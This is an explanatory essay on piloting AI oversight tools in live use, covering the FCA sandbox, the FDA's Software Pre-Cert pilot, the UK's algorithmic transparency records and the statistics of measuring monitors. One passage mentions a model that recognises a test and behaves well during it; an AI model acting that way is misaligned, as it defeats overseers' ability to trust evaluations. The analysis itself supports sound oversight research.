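# Pilot testing of AI oversight tools in live deployments before rules require them

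## What a pilot of an oversight tool is and what it can measure

Regulators and companies sometimes try out a way of checking an AI system on real users before any law requires the check. An early example was a test of fully automated financial advice in the United Kingdom. The company ran it under a scheme that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, opened in June 2016 to let companies test new services under its supervision. Customers filled in an online questionnaire and immediately received recommendations. The company told them not to act on these until they received a second message, and in the meantime a qualified adviser checked the recommendations. The test was still running at the time of the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), which doesn't give figures for how often the advisers overruled the algorithm or how long a check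 took. Legislators would need both numbers if they wanted to require such checks of every automated adviser.

### Products, tools and the words for testing them

An oversight tool is a way of checking or limiting an AI system, such as the delay and human check in that test. Other examples are a program that reads a chatbot's conversations and flags the dangerous ones, an outside audit, a hidden statistical mark in machine-written text, and an entry in a public register. A pilot is a time-limited trial with chosen participants, run to learn whether something works before adopting it widely.

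When a trial tests a product and an oversight tool together, it is easy to learn a good deal about the product and nothing about the tool. If no customer in the FCA test had received bad advice, the algorithm might have been good, or it might have been poor and the advisers might have caught its mistakes. Only a count of the advisers' corrections could show which. In another test under the same scheme, an adviser sat in on the automated advice and could correct a recommendation before it reached the customer. The firm could then use the corrections to amend the algorithm. That is a sensible use of the check, but improving the product is different from finding out whether the check itself is worth its cost.

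Live testing means testing on real users, patients or traffic rather than on stored data or in a simulation. Shadow mode is a cautious form of live testing in which the tool runs on real cases and records its output, but nobody acts on that output. Guidance is a regulator's published advice on how to meet a duty. It is not binding by itself, but in the FCA's scheme a firm that followed guidance written for its own case could count on the regulator not to take action against it.

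A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises selected firms while they test a product, gives them advice and sometimes relaxes rules for them. This is a working definition, because no universally accepted one exists, as the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* notes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a think tank's comparison of schemes in five jurisdictions, lists the usual features: an application process, cohorts of four to twenty organisations, a test period of three months to two years, and often a report at the end. Many things called sandboxes have none of these. Meta used the name for a set of advertising features, and Harvard used it for a service that lets its students try language models. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) makes a useful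 distinction between a technical sandbox, where developers run tests outside any formal legal framework, and a regulatory one, where an authority takes part and interprets the law as it applies to the system being tested.

Live testing does not need a sandbox either. *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes* (Ruschemeier, 2025) summarises an analysis by Nathan Genicot and Thiago Guimaraes Moraes, who read the EU's AI Act as treating sandboxes and real-world testing as two separate instruments. They see real-world testing as mostly a last step before a product goes on sale, from which regulators learn little.

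### How the sandbox travelled from finance to AI

Programmers had long used "sandbox" to mean a closed environment in which code can run without touching the rest of a system. The British Treasury asked the FCA to find out whether a regulator could offer something similar, and the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) concluded that it could offer a "safe space" where firms might test new services without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences. The idea responded to two complaints. Firms without a licence had to pay for one before they could find out whether anybody wanted their product, and firms with a licence feared that the regulator would object afterwards. The FCA could therefore grant a restricted licence for the test alone, waive some of its own rules, issue guidance to a single firm, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action over the test. The first case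 study was automated advice that human advisers reviewed before any money moved.

The FCA received 146 applications for its first two cohorts and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test. Other regulators quickly copied the scheme, and Buscemi and colleagues report that more than 70 jurisdictions had a sandbox by the early 2020s. Sandboxes began to cover AI largely through data protection authorities, because these already had power over any system that processes personal data. Norway's data protection authority set up an AI sandbox in 2020. *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), a survey by the think tank Datasphere Initiative, counted 66 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology in January 2025, of which 31 were national schemes aimed at AI. The AI Act now requires every EU member state to provide an AI sandbox.

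The FCA created the original scheme to increase competition in financial services, so it looked at how fast firms reached the market and whether they attracted investors. That focus carried over into most later research on whether sandboxes work. These measures track a product's commercial success, but they don't show whether an oversight tool catches what it should. A scheme designed around launches has no particular reason to record that.

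### Four orders of pilot and rule

A pilot can come before a binding rule on the same matter. A 2024 Utah law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can exempt companies from state rules for up to two years while they develop pilot programmes. The office spent its first half-year on mental health, and the legislature then passed a law on mental-health chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum treats the chatbot law as a product of the programme. It may well be, but the order of events does not prove it, because legislators worried about chatbots could have acted without any pilot.

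A pilot can also run after a legislature has adopted a rule but before the rule applies. Participants then work out what compliance takes, because the duty itself is already settled. Spain's sandbox for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk fits this pattern, although the royal decree behind it dates from 2023, a year before the Act became law.

In a third sequence, the pilot leads to guidance but no new law. France's data protection authority worked with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. Afterwards the authority recommended standard prompts that tell users to enter as little personal data as possible, and filters that block terms related to sensitive data. No new law followed, and none was needed, because the law already required collecting as little data as possible. Singapore's policy is to prefer this approach.

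Finally, a pilot can end with neither a rule nor guidance, as the US Food and Drug Administration's trial of pre-certifying software makers did. Such a pilot can still be worthwhile if it shows that a tool is useless, because that avoids the cost of a rule requiring it.

The Datasphere Initiative, a think tank, instead sorts sandboxes by whether they open before, during or after the making of a rule. A regulator can choose that timing, but the outcome becomes visible only later. When Brazil's data protection authority opened an AI sandbox before the country had an AI law, nobody could have said which of the four orders it would follow. Timing can also affect who takes part. One expert the think tank consulted expected small firms and start-ups to want a sandbox before regulation, and thought larger companies might wait until they knew the rules. A regulator who pilots early may therefore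 learn mostly about small firms.

### What there is to measure

A pilot can first measure detection, which is the share of harmful cases that the tool catches, along with its false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that watch other AI models for misbehaviour, defines the miss rate as the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate, or false positive rate, as the share of harmless cases that it flags. The false alarm rate matters as well as the miss rate because too many false alarms overwhelm the people who have to deal with them.

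Stored data can partly answer these questions, but it includes no users and cannot show what the tool costs to run inside a working organisation or how many hours staff spend on its output. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes the limits of such testing for detectors of faked voices and faces. A detector may do well on a benchmark and badly on a compressed video call. Even if it does well on the call, its warning may come after the victim has sent the money, or the victim may ignore it. The paper cites an attempted impersonation of a Ferrari executive, which the recipient stopped without a classifier by asking about something that the recipient and the executive both knew. It therefore proposes counting the attacks prevented before the victim complies and the legitimate calls that go through undisturbed, and measuring how early the warning comes.

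A trial in shadow mode can measure a monitor's detections, false alarms and computing costs at no risk to anyone, which is a lot to learn from a first trial. But because nobody sees the output, we can't know until the tool goes live whether users will change their behaviour, or whether reviewers will accept its verdicts without checking them, which researchers call automation bias.

A pilot can also test the wording of a requirement. Some firms in the FCA's scheme planned to underwrite insurance during their tests, but many of them could not meet the entry conditions for insurers. They could get round this by acting as intermediaries and leaving the underwriting to an established company. That rule was clear enough, and the trial showed which firms it excluded. A pilot of a draft AI duty, such as one to report "serious incidents", is likely to show first that companies interpret the wording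 differently. If ten companies apply the same sentence to the same month of logs and one reports two incidents while another reports two hundred, the sentence needs rewriting.

### A monitor looking for rare harm

If a chatbot handles 1,000,000 interactions a day and 100 of them are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones finds 90. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless interactions. Its precision, the share of flagged interactions that are harmful, is then under 2%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% reduces the false alarms to about 500 a day and raises precision to about 15%.

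| Harmful interactions per million | False positive rate | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 9,000 | about 4,950 | 65% |
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 450,000 | 2,500 | 99.4% |

If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag, the monitor in the first row requires 32 people working a full eight-hour day, and the one in the second row requires about four. A company might run the second monitor for years but would switch off the first within a month.

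The last row shows the monitor from the first row on a test set in which half the cases are harmful, a common design. The monitor is the same, but its precision rises from under 2% to over 99%, so a vendor's precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test set. Ho and colleagues therefore want precision reported only together with the share of harmful cases expected in deployment. A live pilot routinely provides that share, which may be the most useful thing it adds to laboratory testing.

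The 90% figure is much harder to measure, because it requires finding the harmful interactions that the monitor did not flag. The example has only ten of those among roughly 995,000 unflagged interactions. A reviewer who reads 3,000 unflagged conversations at random will almost certainly find none of them, and that result would not be enough to confirm the 90%.

Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes what is now usually called the rule of three. Under this rule, if an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for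 p gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *R-BED* (2026) tabulates the exact formula for AI evaluations: showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10% takes 29 trials without an event, compared with 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

So the reviewer's 3,000 clean conversations put the limit at 0.1%. At that rate, the day's traffic could include about 1,000 missed harmful interactions, ten times as many as the example contains in total. The review therefore provides almost no information about the miss rate.

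Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test result should change someone's mind. Suppose a system gives no harmful answers to 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used safety benchmark named AdvBench. Someone who thought the true failure rate was equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05% should lower their belief in the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, however, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds of the higher one. Small tests are therefore adequate for common failures but close to useless for rare ones, and adding more prompts of the same sort is a slow way to improve them. A test that better separates safe systems from unsafe ones is quicker. In Kaur's illustrative example, an attack succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe system and once in ten against a safe one. A single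 failed attempt then gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts do when testing for a failure rate of 0.1%. A pilot should therefore plant known harmful cases in the traffic and measure how many the monitor catches, because waiting for natural ones takes too long, although planted cases will resemble what the testers thought of.

All these limits assume independent cases. Three thousand conversations with thirty people provide fewer than three thousand independent trials, perhaps closer to thirty. Kaur raises a worse possibility, that a model recognises a test and behaves well during it. Every trial would then reflect the same decision, and more trials would add little information. Live traffic offers some protection because it is real deployment, so a model is less likely to recognise it as a test.

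### Volunteers and missing comparisons

A limit of 3/n also holds only for cases like those in the sample, and the participants in a voluntary pilot are not a random sample. In the FCA's scheme, 146 firms chose to apply, and the regulator picked 50 using criteria that included whether a firm had put proper resources into understanding the rules and reducing the risks. That is a reasonable way to protect customers, but it means the firms in the trial were, by design, better prepared than those outside it.

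The published results have the same problem. The FCA cited as signs of success that 75% of the first cohort had completed testing and that around 90% of those firms were moving towards a wider launch. Together, these figures mean that about two thirds of the accepted firms were moving towards a wider launch after testing. The FCA did not publish the natural comparison, which is how the rejected applicants fared in the same months.

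Small cohorts add further uncertainty. If twenty companies pilot a monitoring requirement and all of them manage it, the failure rate among similar companies could still be as high as about 14%, using the exact 95% bound that the rule of three approximates. With four companies, the bound is above 50%. The larger difficulty is that a rule will also bind companies that stayed out of the pilot, and they may not be similar to those that joined.

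Volunteers will often make an oversight tool look better than it would across the whole industry, because a developer that already logs every conversation finds a logging duty easy to meet and is glad to show it. But volunteers can also make a tool look worse. The FCA's scheme was most popular with start-ups, and a duty that a large bank would hardly notice may ruin a start-up. The OECD advises authorities to attract a mix of small and large firms from different sectors. This helps correct for firm size, but it does little about the bias towards well-prepared firms, since the large firms have also chosen to take part.

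The users may be volunteers too. One of the FCA's proposed safeguards, borrowed from clinical trials, was to test only on customers who had given informed consent. This restriction makes a test of a savings app only slightly less accurate. But it excludes most of the cases that a tool for detecting misuse is meant to find, because people who plan to defraud someone with a chatbot do not agree to have their conversations monitored.

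To measure a tool's effect, a pilot also needs an estimate of what would have happened without it. If complaints fall by a third during a pilot, the monitor may have caused the drop, or the developer may have released a better model in the same week, or the worst users may have moved to a rival service. Comparing the weeks before with the weeks after cannot separate these explanations. One test in the FCA's 2017 account had a control group: customers of a large firm who used an app that suggested transfers to savings saved markedly more than similar customers without it. The account does not mention assigning customers to the two groups at random.

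For oversight tools, *R-BED* recommends running otherwise identical tests with the control switched on and switched off, then dividing the upper bound on the harm rate with the control by the lower bound without it. This ratio is deliberately pessimistic, so a tool that still looks good by it probably is good. In a live deployment, shadow mode can provide the "off" half of the test. The monitor reads all the traffic, but staff act on its flags in only a random half of the conversations. On the figures above, some 45 harmful conversations a day would then carry a flag that nobody follows up. A developer may accept that for minor breaches of its terms, but is unlikely to when a user describes a plan to hurt someone. Once reviewers start stepping in on the most serious flags, the comparison is no longer valid for the cases a rule would most need to cover.

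## The US software pre-certification pilot, which ended without a rule

From 2017 to 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, ran a pilot called Software Pre-Cert. It explored whether the FDA could assess a software maker once and then review its individual products less closely, so the oversight tool being tested was the regulator's own method of review. FDA staff made the comparison missing from the FCA's scheme by assessing some software twice, once by the normal procedure and once by the lighter one the agency hoped to adopt. The pilot ended without a rule because the FDA concluded that it could not put the lighter method into practice under existing law. The tests had also left some doubt about whether the method worked.

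### Judging the company first

The American system for regulating medical devices dates from 1976 and suits physical devices, which makers change every few months or years, whereas developers change software every few weeks or months. FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the working model for the pilot, argued that the agency's usual procedure could keep new and improved medical software from patients. The pilot covered software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device, which could include software that uses machine learning.

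FDA staff would first appraise the company on five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture" of looking for problems and learning from them. The company could choose which business unit to put forward and which of its own measurements to show. Each new product would then be placed in a risk category. If the company had passed the appraisal, it could sell a lower-risk product without review, and a riskier one would get a shorter review that relied on what the appraisal had already covered. The company would keep collecting data on how its products performed in use and share its metrics with the FDA. Recurring problems, or a merger that affected the company's quality system, could trigger a new appraisal.

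Products still had to meet the same legal standard, a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, but the FDA would rely on different evidence. The method assumes that companies that consistently follow good processes for developing, monitoring and maintaining software will produce safe and effective software, a premise the agency spelled out in its closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). This is plausible for coding errors but weaker for clinical ones. A team can fix every bug within a day and still sell an app that recommends the wrong dose because the study behind it was poor.

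Three Democratic senators, Patty Murray, Elizabeth Warren and Tina Smith, raised a similar objection in an October 2018 letter quoted by the trade news site MedTech Dive. They complained that the pilot relied on standards for designing and maintaining software, and on data collected after products went on sale, to shorten or eliminate review before sale.

### Nine volunteers

The FDA chose nine companies in September 2017. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, reported that more than 100 had applied. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory affairs, listed the nine as Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before collecting the same information from ten or more people or organisations.

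Even if none of the nine companies had later sold an unsafe product, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate among similar companies would be about 28%. The group included both large and small firms, but all of them were volunteers.

In 2019 the FDA invited other companies to volunteer as test cases. According to its page for volunteers, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program*, companies needed a record of developing good software and no outstanding compliance problems with the agency. They also had to share their performance measures, accept site visits and provide data on their products after sale. These terms meant that the FDA would see mostly good companies, but an appraisal is useful only if it can tell good companies from bad ones.

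### Reviewing the same product twice

The first tests used applications the FDA had already reviewed. According to a mid-year update (FDA, 2019), the pilot team wrote a mock appraisal summary, based on its visits to participants and on public comments, and cut the original applications down to the parts a shorter review would use. Experienced reviewers read both and generally reported having enough information to reach a decision. The FDA took this as a sign that the method was feasible.

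The result is weaker than it sounds, partly because the reviewers read a mock-up summary, not a real appraisal of the company. The update also omits the share of their decisions that matched the original ones and the number of products in the sample that the FDA had originally turned down. In 2020 the agency planned to draw more test cases from products it had already authorised. Such a sample can show whether a light review wrongly holds up good products, but not how often it passes bad ones, which matters more to a regulator.

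Reviewers also disliked short summaries of an appraisal, which raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. Reviewers worked best with either a bare statement that the company had passed or a full report they could study.

From 2019 the FDA also tested the new method on new applications. RAPS reported that one from Pear Therapeutics was to be among them. The method ran in shadow mode, so every product went through the normal review, which alone decided whether it could go on sale, and staff separately assessed a mock package they had put together under the new method.

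Each appraisal took three to four days, compared with the FDA's estimate of five. Each team had at least five specialists, covering software, clinical questions, review before sale, compliance and business operations, so one appraisal took at least 15 to 20 working days of staff time, without counting preparation. During the COVID-19 pandemic the agency moved much of the work online. It found that remote appraisals were still valuable, though in-person visits went considerably deeper.

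FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports a less encouraging result from comparing the two reviews. The agency hid parts of the software documentation from reviewers. To reach an outcome comparable to a normal review, reviewers still needed some of the hidden information, but what they needed varied. Documents connecting a product's clinical evaluation to its intended use remained essential. The variation is a problem for a shorter review because the agency has to know in advance what it can safely leave out.

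By 2022 the FDA had not identified any low-risk devices for which an appraisal of the company would be enough by itself. It also found that an appraisal could not replace separate checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It still expected appraisals to shorten the remaining reviews, but by much less than it had promised in the working model. The closing report gives no count of the products that staff reviewed both ways, only the phrase "few devices".

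### What the companies could supply

The FDA could not require participants to share information beyond what was legally required. Participants volunteered a good deal, but they measured things in different ways. From the appraisals, public comments and published research, the agency collected more than 250 overlapping measures and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawing a release after a problem). One measure counts confirmed defects per thousand lines of code, so a company that logs every misplaced button looks worse than one that logs only crashes.

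The appraisals were also hard to compare because the FDA chose not to set criteria before the early visits, to avoid fixing the design too soon. It later acknowledged that the results were not specific enough to properly inform regulatory decisions. Starting without criteria was reasonable, since nobody yet knew which measures mattered. But it meant that five years later the FDA still had to define what a company must show to pass before it could write a rule.

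Companies could easily supply data on how people used their products and how quickly they dealt with safety risks. The FDA had more trouble finding measures of whether the software benefited patients' health. This was a serious gap because the method would replace some checks before sale with monitoring afterwards.

The pilot's terms called for participants to share analytics every quarter. In a later letter, the same three senators pointed out that the FDA did not intend to collect the raw data behind those analytics, according to Health Data Management's *Senators voice concerns with FDA software precertification program*. Without the raw data, the FDA could not have recalculated a company's figures or noticed what the company had left out.

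### A result the regulator could not adopt

The legal difficulty came from the FDA's decision to use De Novo classification for the pilot, a US procedure for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. When the FDA authorises such a device, it also sets "special controls", which are requirements for that type of device. Later makers can then reach the market by showing that their products meet the same controls and are substantially equivalent to the first one.

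In its test plan, the FDA (2019) proposed special controls that might include parts of the company appraisal or a duty to collect data after sale. These controls would have applied to the type of device, and so to any competitor with an equivalent product, even if it had never joined the pilot. Limiting the pilot to De Novo also left too few products for the FDA to try its method on a broad sample. The FCA had been able to waive some of its own rules for a test, but the FDA was constrained by device classes that Congress had created.

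People outside the agency had anticipated this. In their 2018 letter, the senators asked which legal powers the FDA was using and whether it would need new ones to certify companies outside a pilot. In a later letter, they challenged De Novo as a legal basis. Bakul Patel, who led the agency's digital health work, had told an industry conference in September 2018 that the FDA planned to run the pilot under its existing powers. Brad Thompson, a lawyer for a coalition of companies interested in clinical decision software, was unconvinced. In remarks reproduced by his firm, Epstein Becker Green, he accused the agency of having "waffled" between designing a programme that fitted the law and leaving the legal question for later.

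The two sides were partly talking about different things, because the FDA had the power to run a pilot with volunteers but not to act on the result. It had conceded in the January 2019 working model that the full programme "may require additional statutory authority". In September 2022 it closed the pilot, declared the approach impractical under current law and called for legislation to create a new route alongside the existing ones. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) quoted an expert who had warned the agency early on about its legal powers and felt vindicated.

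Even if Congress had granted the power on the day the pilot closed, the FDA would still have had no pass mark, no common measures and no evidence that a light review catches the products that a full review would reject. The pilot did show in practical detail where the law got in the way, which is useful to anyone drafting a new one. But a legal analysis of the statute would have found the problem with special controls sooner and for less money. In *Digital Health Precertification*, Steve Silverman, once the FDA's head of device compliance, argues for a second attempt with more support from Congress.

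### A narrower change that Congress did enact

About three months after Pre-Cert closed, Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve planned changes to medical devices in advance. A device maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for machine-learning software, which developers may want to retrain whenever they have new data. The FDA had proposed advance approval of such changes for AI devices in 2019, while it was testing Pre-Cert.

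The instrument is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In its original application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results are acceptable. If the FDA authorises the device together with the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. For example, if the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans expects to retrain it for new scanners, its plan could commit it to testing every new version on a fixed set of scans and releasing only versions that miss no more strokes than the last one. If the FDA had authorised the program only for adults, the maker would need a new application to sell it for use on children.

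The law Congress passed in December 2022 expressly allows the FDA to approve these plans, and the agency then issued guidance on what a plan should contain. The UK's medicines regulator has since explored the same idea in a pilot called the AI Airlock. The law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes the FDA as moving over these years from the concept of a new pathway for adaptive algorithms towards detailed recommendations covering a product's whole life.

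The PCCP had a statute behind it, and it also required much less than Pre-Cert. A plan is part of the existing application and covers a single product, so the FDA still examines the device and does not have to decide whether to trust a whole company. Any maker can propose one, so the agency does not depend on a few volunteers. The maker also commits to a test before making the change, whereas the early Pre-Cert appraisals had no criteria set in advance. These differences probably made the plan easier for Congress to accept, though this is an inference.

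However, a PCCP offers a smaller benefit, because it does not shorten the review of the first version and covers only changes that the maker foresaw. It also helps little with drift, in which a program becomes less accurate even though its code has not changed, for example because a hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating older patients.

### Asking how to monitor devices in use

The FDA has since asked for evidence on drift. In November 2024, its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed how to evaluate AI devices after deployment. On September 30, 2025, the agency published *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*, a request for comments, open until December 1, on practical ways to measure real-world performance. The agency asked in particular how to identify and manage drift, including by detecting changes in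 a device's inputs and outputs (Newberger, *Request for Comments*, 2025). It stated that the request was neither draft nor final guidance.

Monitoring was still an open question on August 18, 2026, when FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with comments due by October 19. The paper proposes grading a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also suggests assessing these devices somewhat as doctors are assessed, with benchmarks of knowledge and safety followed by confirmation in realistic clinical conditions. Shadow deployment is one possible form of that confirmation, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). After a device is sold, its manufacturer might have to monitor both the device and the general-purpose model it runs on, which another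 company may have built.

The paper also returns to the trade-off at the centre of Pre-Cert. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The FDA would then depend on good monitoring data, and Pre-Cert's participants had struggled to supply data on health benefits even when they were willing. Companies must already report certain adverse events and product problems to the FDA, but a device that slowly becomes less accurate may never cause an event that anyone recognises as reportable. The agency would therefore need regular performance data, in a common format, from companies that had not volunteered.

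The paper sets no requirements and doesn't commit the FDA to any approach. In September, a Yesil Science blog post, *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), claimed that the government was already letting medical AI reach patients and leaving proof of safety until later. A blog post is weak evidence for so large a change, and the FDA's own announcement two weeks earlier doesn't mention one. In October the agency included guidance on AI among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

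## The UK's algorithmic transparency records, piloted and then made compulsory

Unlike the FDA, the British government turned its pilot into a requirement, though for a much simpler oversight tool. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form on which a public body describes an algorithm it uses. The government publishes each completed form, called a record, on its website. Nine public sector teams helped test the form in 2022, and in February 2024 the government made it compulsory for central departments. This did not need a new law, because the government was instructing its own departments. The pilot improved the form but did little to help get departments to fill it in.

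### What goes into a record

The Central Digital and Data Office, then part of the Cabinet Office, published the first version of the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in November 2021, with help from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. The office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) explains that officials had first asked outside experts and civil society groups what they wanted to know, then run a three-week study in which members of the public designed their own transparency measures. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, the research firm BritainThinks' report on that study, found that participants had little personal interest in the information but still thought all of it should be available.

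The form therefore has two tiers. The first briefly explains to the general public what the tool does and why the body uses it. The second, for journalists, researchers and campaigners, covers who is responsible for the tool, how it works, what part people play in the decision, what data it uses, and what risks the body has found.

*Registration Inbox AI* (2022) is an early record from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Organisations that process personal information pay the ICO a fee, and its program sorts about 23,000 emails a month from them, looking for requests to change a business address. If the program is at least 80% certain that it has found one, it replies with a link to an online form. Otherwise the sender gets a standard acknowledgement.

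In the second tier, the ICO names its Business Services team as responsible for the program and a project manager as the senior owner. A contractor, ICS.AI, developed the program with Microsoft, using a simple statistical method and past emails to the same inbox. The ICO lists the risks that a customer might get the wrong automatic reply and that the ICO might fail to tell people it was using their emails for training. It updated its privacy notice to address the second risk. It offers no appeal because, it says, the program makes no decisions.

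A reader can learn a good deal from the record, but it gives no measured error rate. The 80% is the program's own estimate of its certainty, and the form had no field for performance at the time. Each percentage point of error would mean about 230 wrongly sorted emails a month. In response to the first risk, the ICO says that a misclassified email gets the acknowledgement. That is true when the program misses an address change, but an unrelated email scored above 80% would get the link. This hardly matters for an inbox, but it would matter a lot for a tool that helps decide who gets a benefit.

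### What the nine teams changed

The pilot began in January 2022. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Piloting the UK algorithmic transparency standard* (2022), each team chose one of its own tools and worked through the form with officials in a workshop. The team then drafted a record with the officials' support, discussed the experience in a second workshop and published the record. The first two records, published on June 1, 2022, described QCovid, which predicts a person's risk from coronavirus, and a program that suggests related pages on the government website. Officials also met nearly 100 representatives of companies that sell such tools.

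The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022) lists the participants as Bristol City Council, the Food Standards Agency, the National Archives, the ICO, the government website's data team, a joint health service and health department team, and three police organisations: Police Scotland, West Midlands Police, and Hampshire and Thames Valley Police.

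The teams generally supported the idea. The QCovid team thought a record could help explain clinical recommendations to patients, and teams found that the form prompted useful questions inside their organisations. But they wanted clearer instructions on how much detail to give, and they didn't know who should fill in the form or at what point in a tool's life.

Neither write-up gives the time a record took. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), its guidance for public bodies, estimates that most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. Gathering the information probably takes longer, since it may come from operational staff, data scientists and an outside supplier. Lawyers, press officers and senior managers may then have to approve the record. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording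 Standard* (2024) reports that the government allowed about nine weeks when it later invited teams to write their records in groups. Nine weeks is a better estimate than five hours for a department planning its work.

*Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people from police organisations and six from companies, held while the pilot was running. The interviewees agreed that the scope was unclear, and some wondered whether it included personnel software or tools that forces already used. Some wanted to publish a short early version to get feedback, while others didn't want experiments in public view. One expected forces to apply exemptions unevenly, as they already did with freedom of information requests. Another worry was that some suppliers would refuse to reveal how their products worked.

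In October 2022 officials published a revised form with new fields for the tool's performance, which the ICO's record had lacked, and for how complete and representative the data were. They also merged two overlapping sections and added an optional field for describing the whole tool in one place. New guidance advised teams to start a record during development but publish it only when the tool reached piloting or deployment.

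These changes dealt with much of what the teams had found confusing, and they were easy to make while only a few teams were using the form. Without a pilot, as with New York City's law on audits of hiring software, regulators have to fix such problems after the rule is binding. The pilot could not reveal every problem, because few public bodies were using large language models in 2022. A fourth version of the form, in May 2025, suited these and other bought-in models better.

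### From invitation to instruction

When the UK government launched the standard in 2021, it cited an earlier call to oblige public bodies to be transparent when they use algorithms in significant decisions about individuals. In February 2022, about a month into the pilot, Public Law Project's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard Pilot* (2022) argued for putting that obligation into law. The legal charity said that, in its experience, departments were generally unwilling to share information about their algorithms.

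It also objected to the criteria for choosing which tools to record first. Under these, a tool that supported decisions had to meet a technical specification as well as affect the public, although a few simple rules can deny someone a benefit as easily as a neural network can. It opposed letting public bodies decide their own exemptions. It proposed that they submit every record, that the people running the standard decide what to withhold, and that an independent regulator such as the ICO be able to review those decisions.

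The government announced the requirement on February 6, 2024, but did not publish the detailed rules until December 17, in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). They apply to government departments and to arm's-length bodies, such as executive agencies, that serve the public or routinely deal with it. A body must publish a record for any tool, in a pilot or in full use, that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences a decision affecting people outside government. The rules omit the technical condition that Public Law Project had criticised, though their definition of a tool still refers to "complex algorithms".

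Whether a tool needs a record depends on how a public body uses it. A program that turns handwriting into text needs no record if it is digitising an archive, but it does if it reads application forms, because poor performance on some people's handwriting could affect who succeeds. A model that forecasts demand for a service also needs no record if it doesn't influence decisions about individuals.

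The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Officials imagine that someone has requested the full record under the Act, and they publish whatever they would have had to release. Where information is exempt, they usually give a vaguer description or leave the field blank with a reason. A department publishes nothing only in the rare case where it could not confirm that the tool exists. Under the policy, departments should avoid using commercial confidentiality too broadly and should tell bidders early what they will have to disclose. Each department decides what to withhold about its own tools, contrary to Public Law Project's advice.

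The requirement is government policy rather than statute. The UK government's current instructions, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, call it a "commitment". The policy sets no penalty for departments that ignore it. The closest thing to a sanction came in February 2025, when the government added compliance to its digital spending controls, as PublicTechnology reported in *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). This could put strong pressure on departments that need approval for new systems, but it would probably have less effect on tools they already run.

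### How many records there are

The first phase of the rollout began in March 2024 and covered 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority, HMRC. Each organisation had to search for its own tools, decide which were in scope and write the records.

| Date | Published records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 2 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| May 2024 | 6 (59 minus the 53 added in the following year) | Government Digital Service |
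| Early May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
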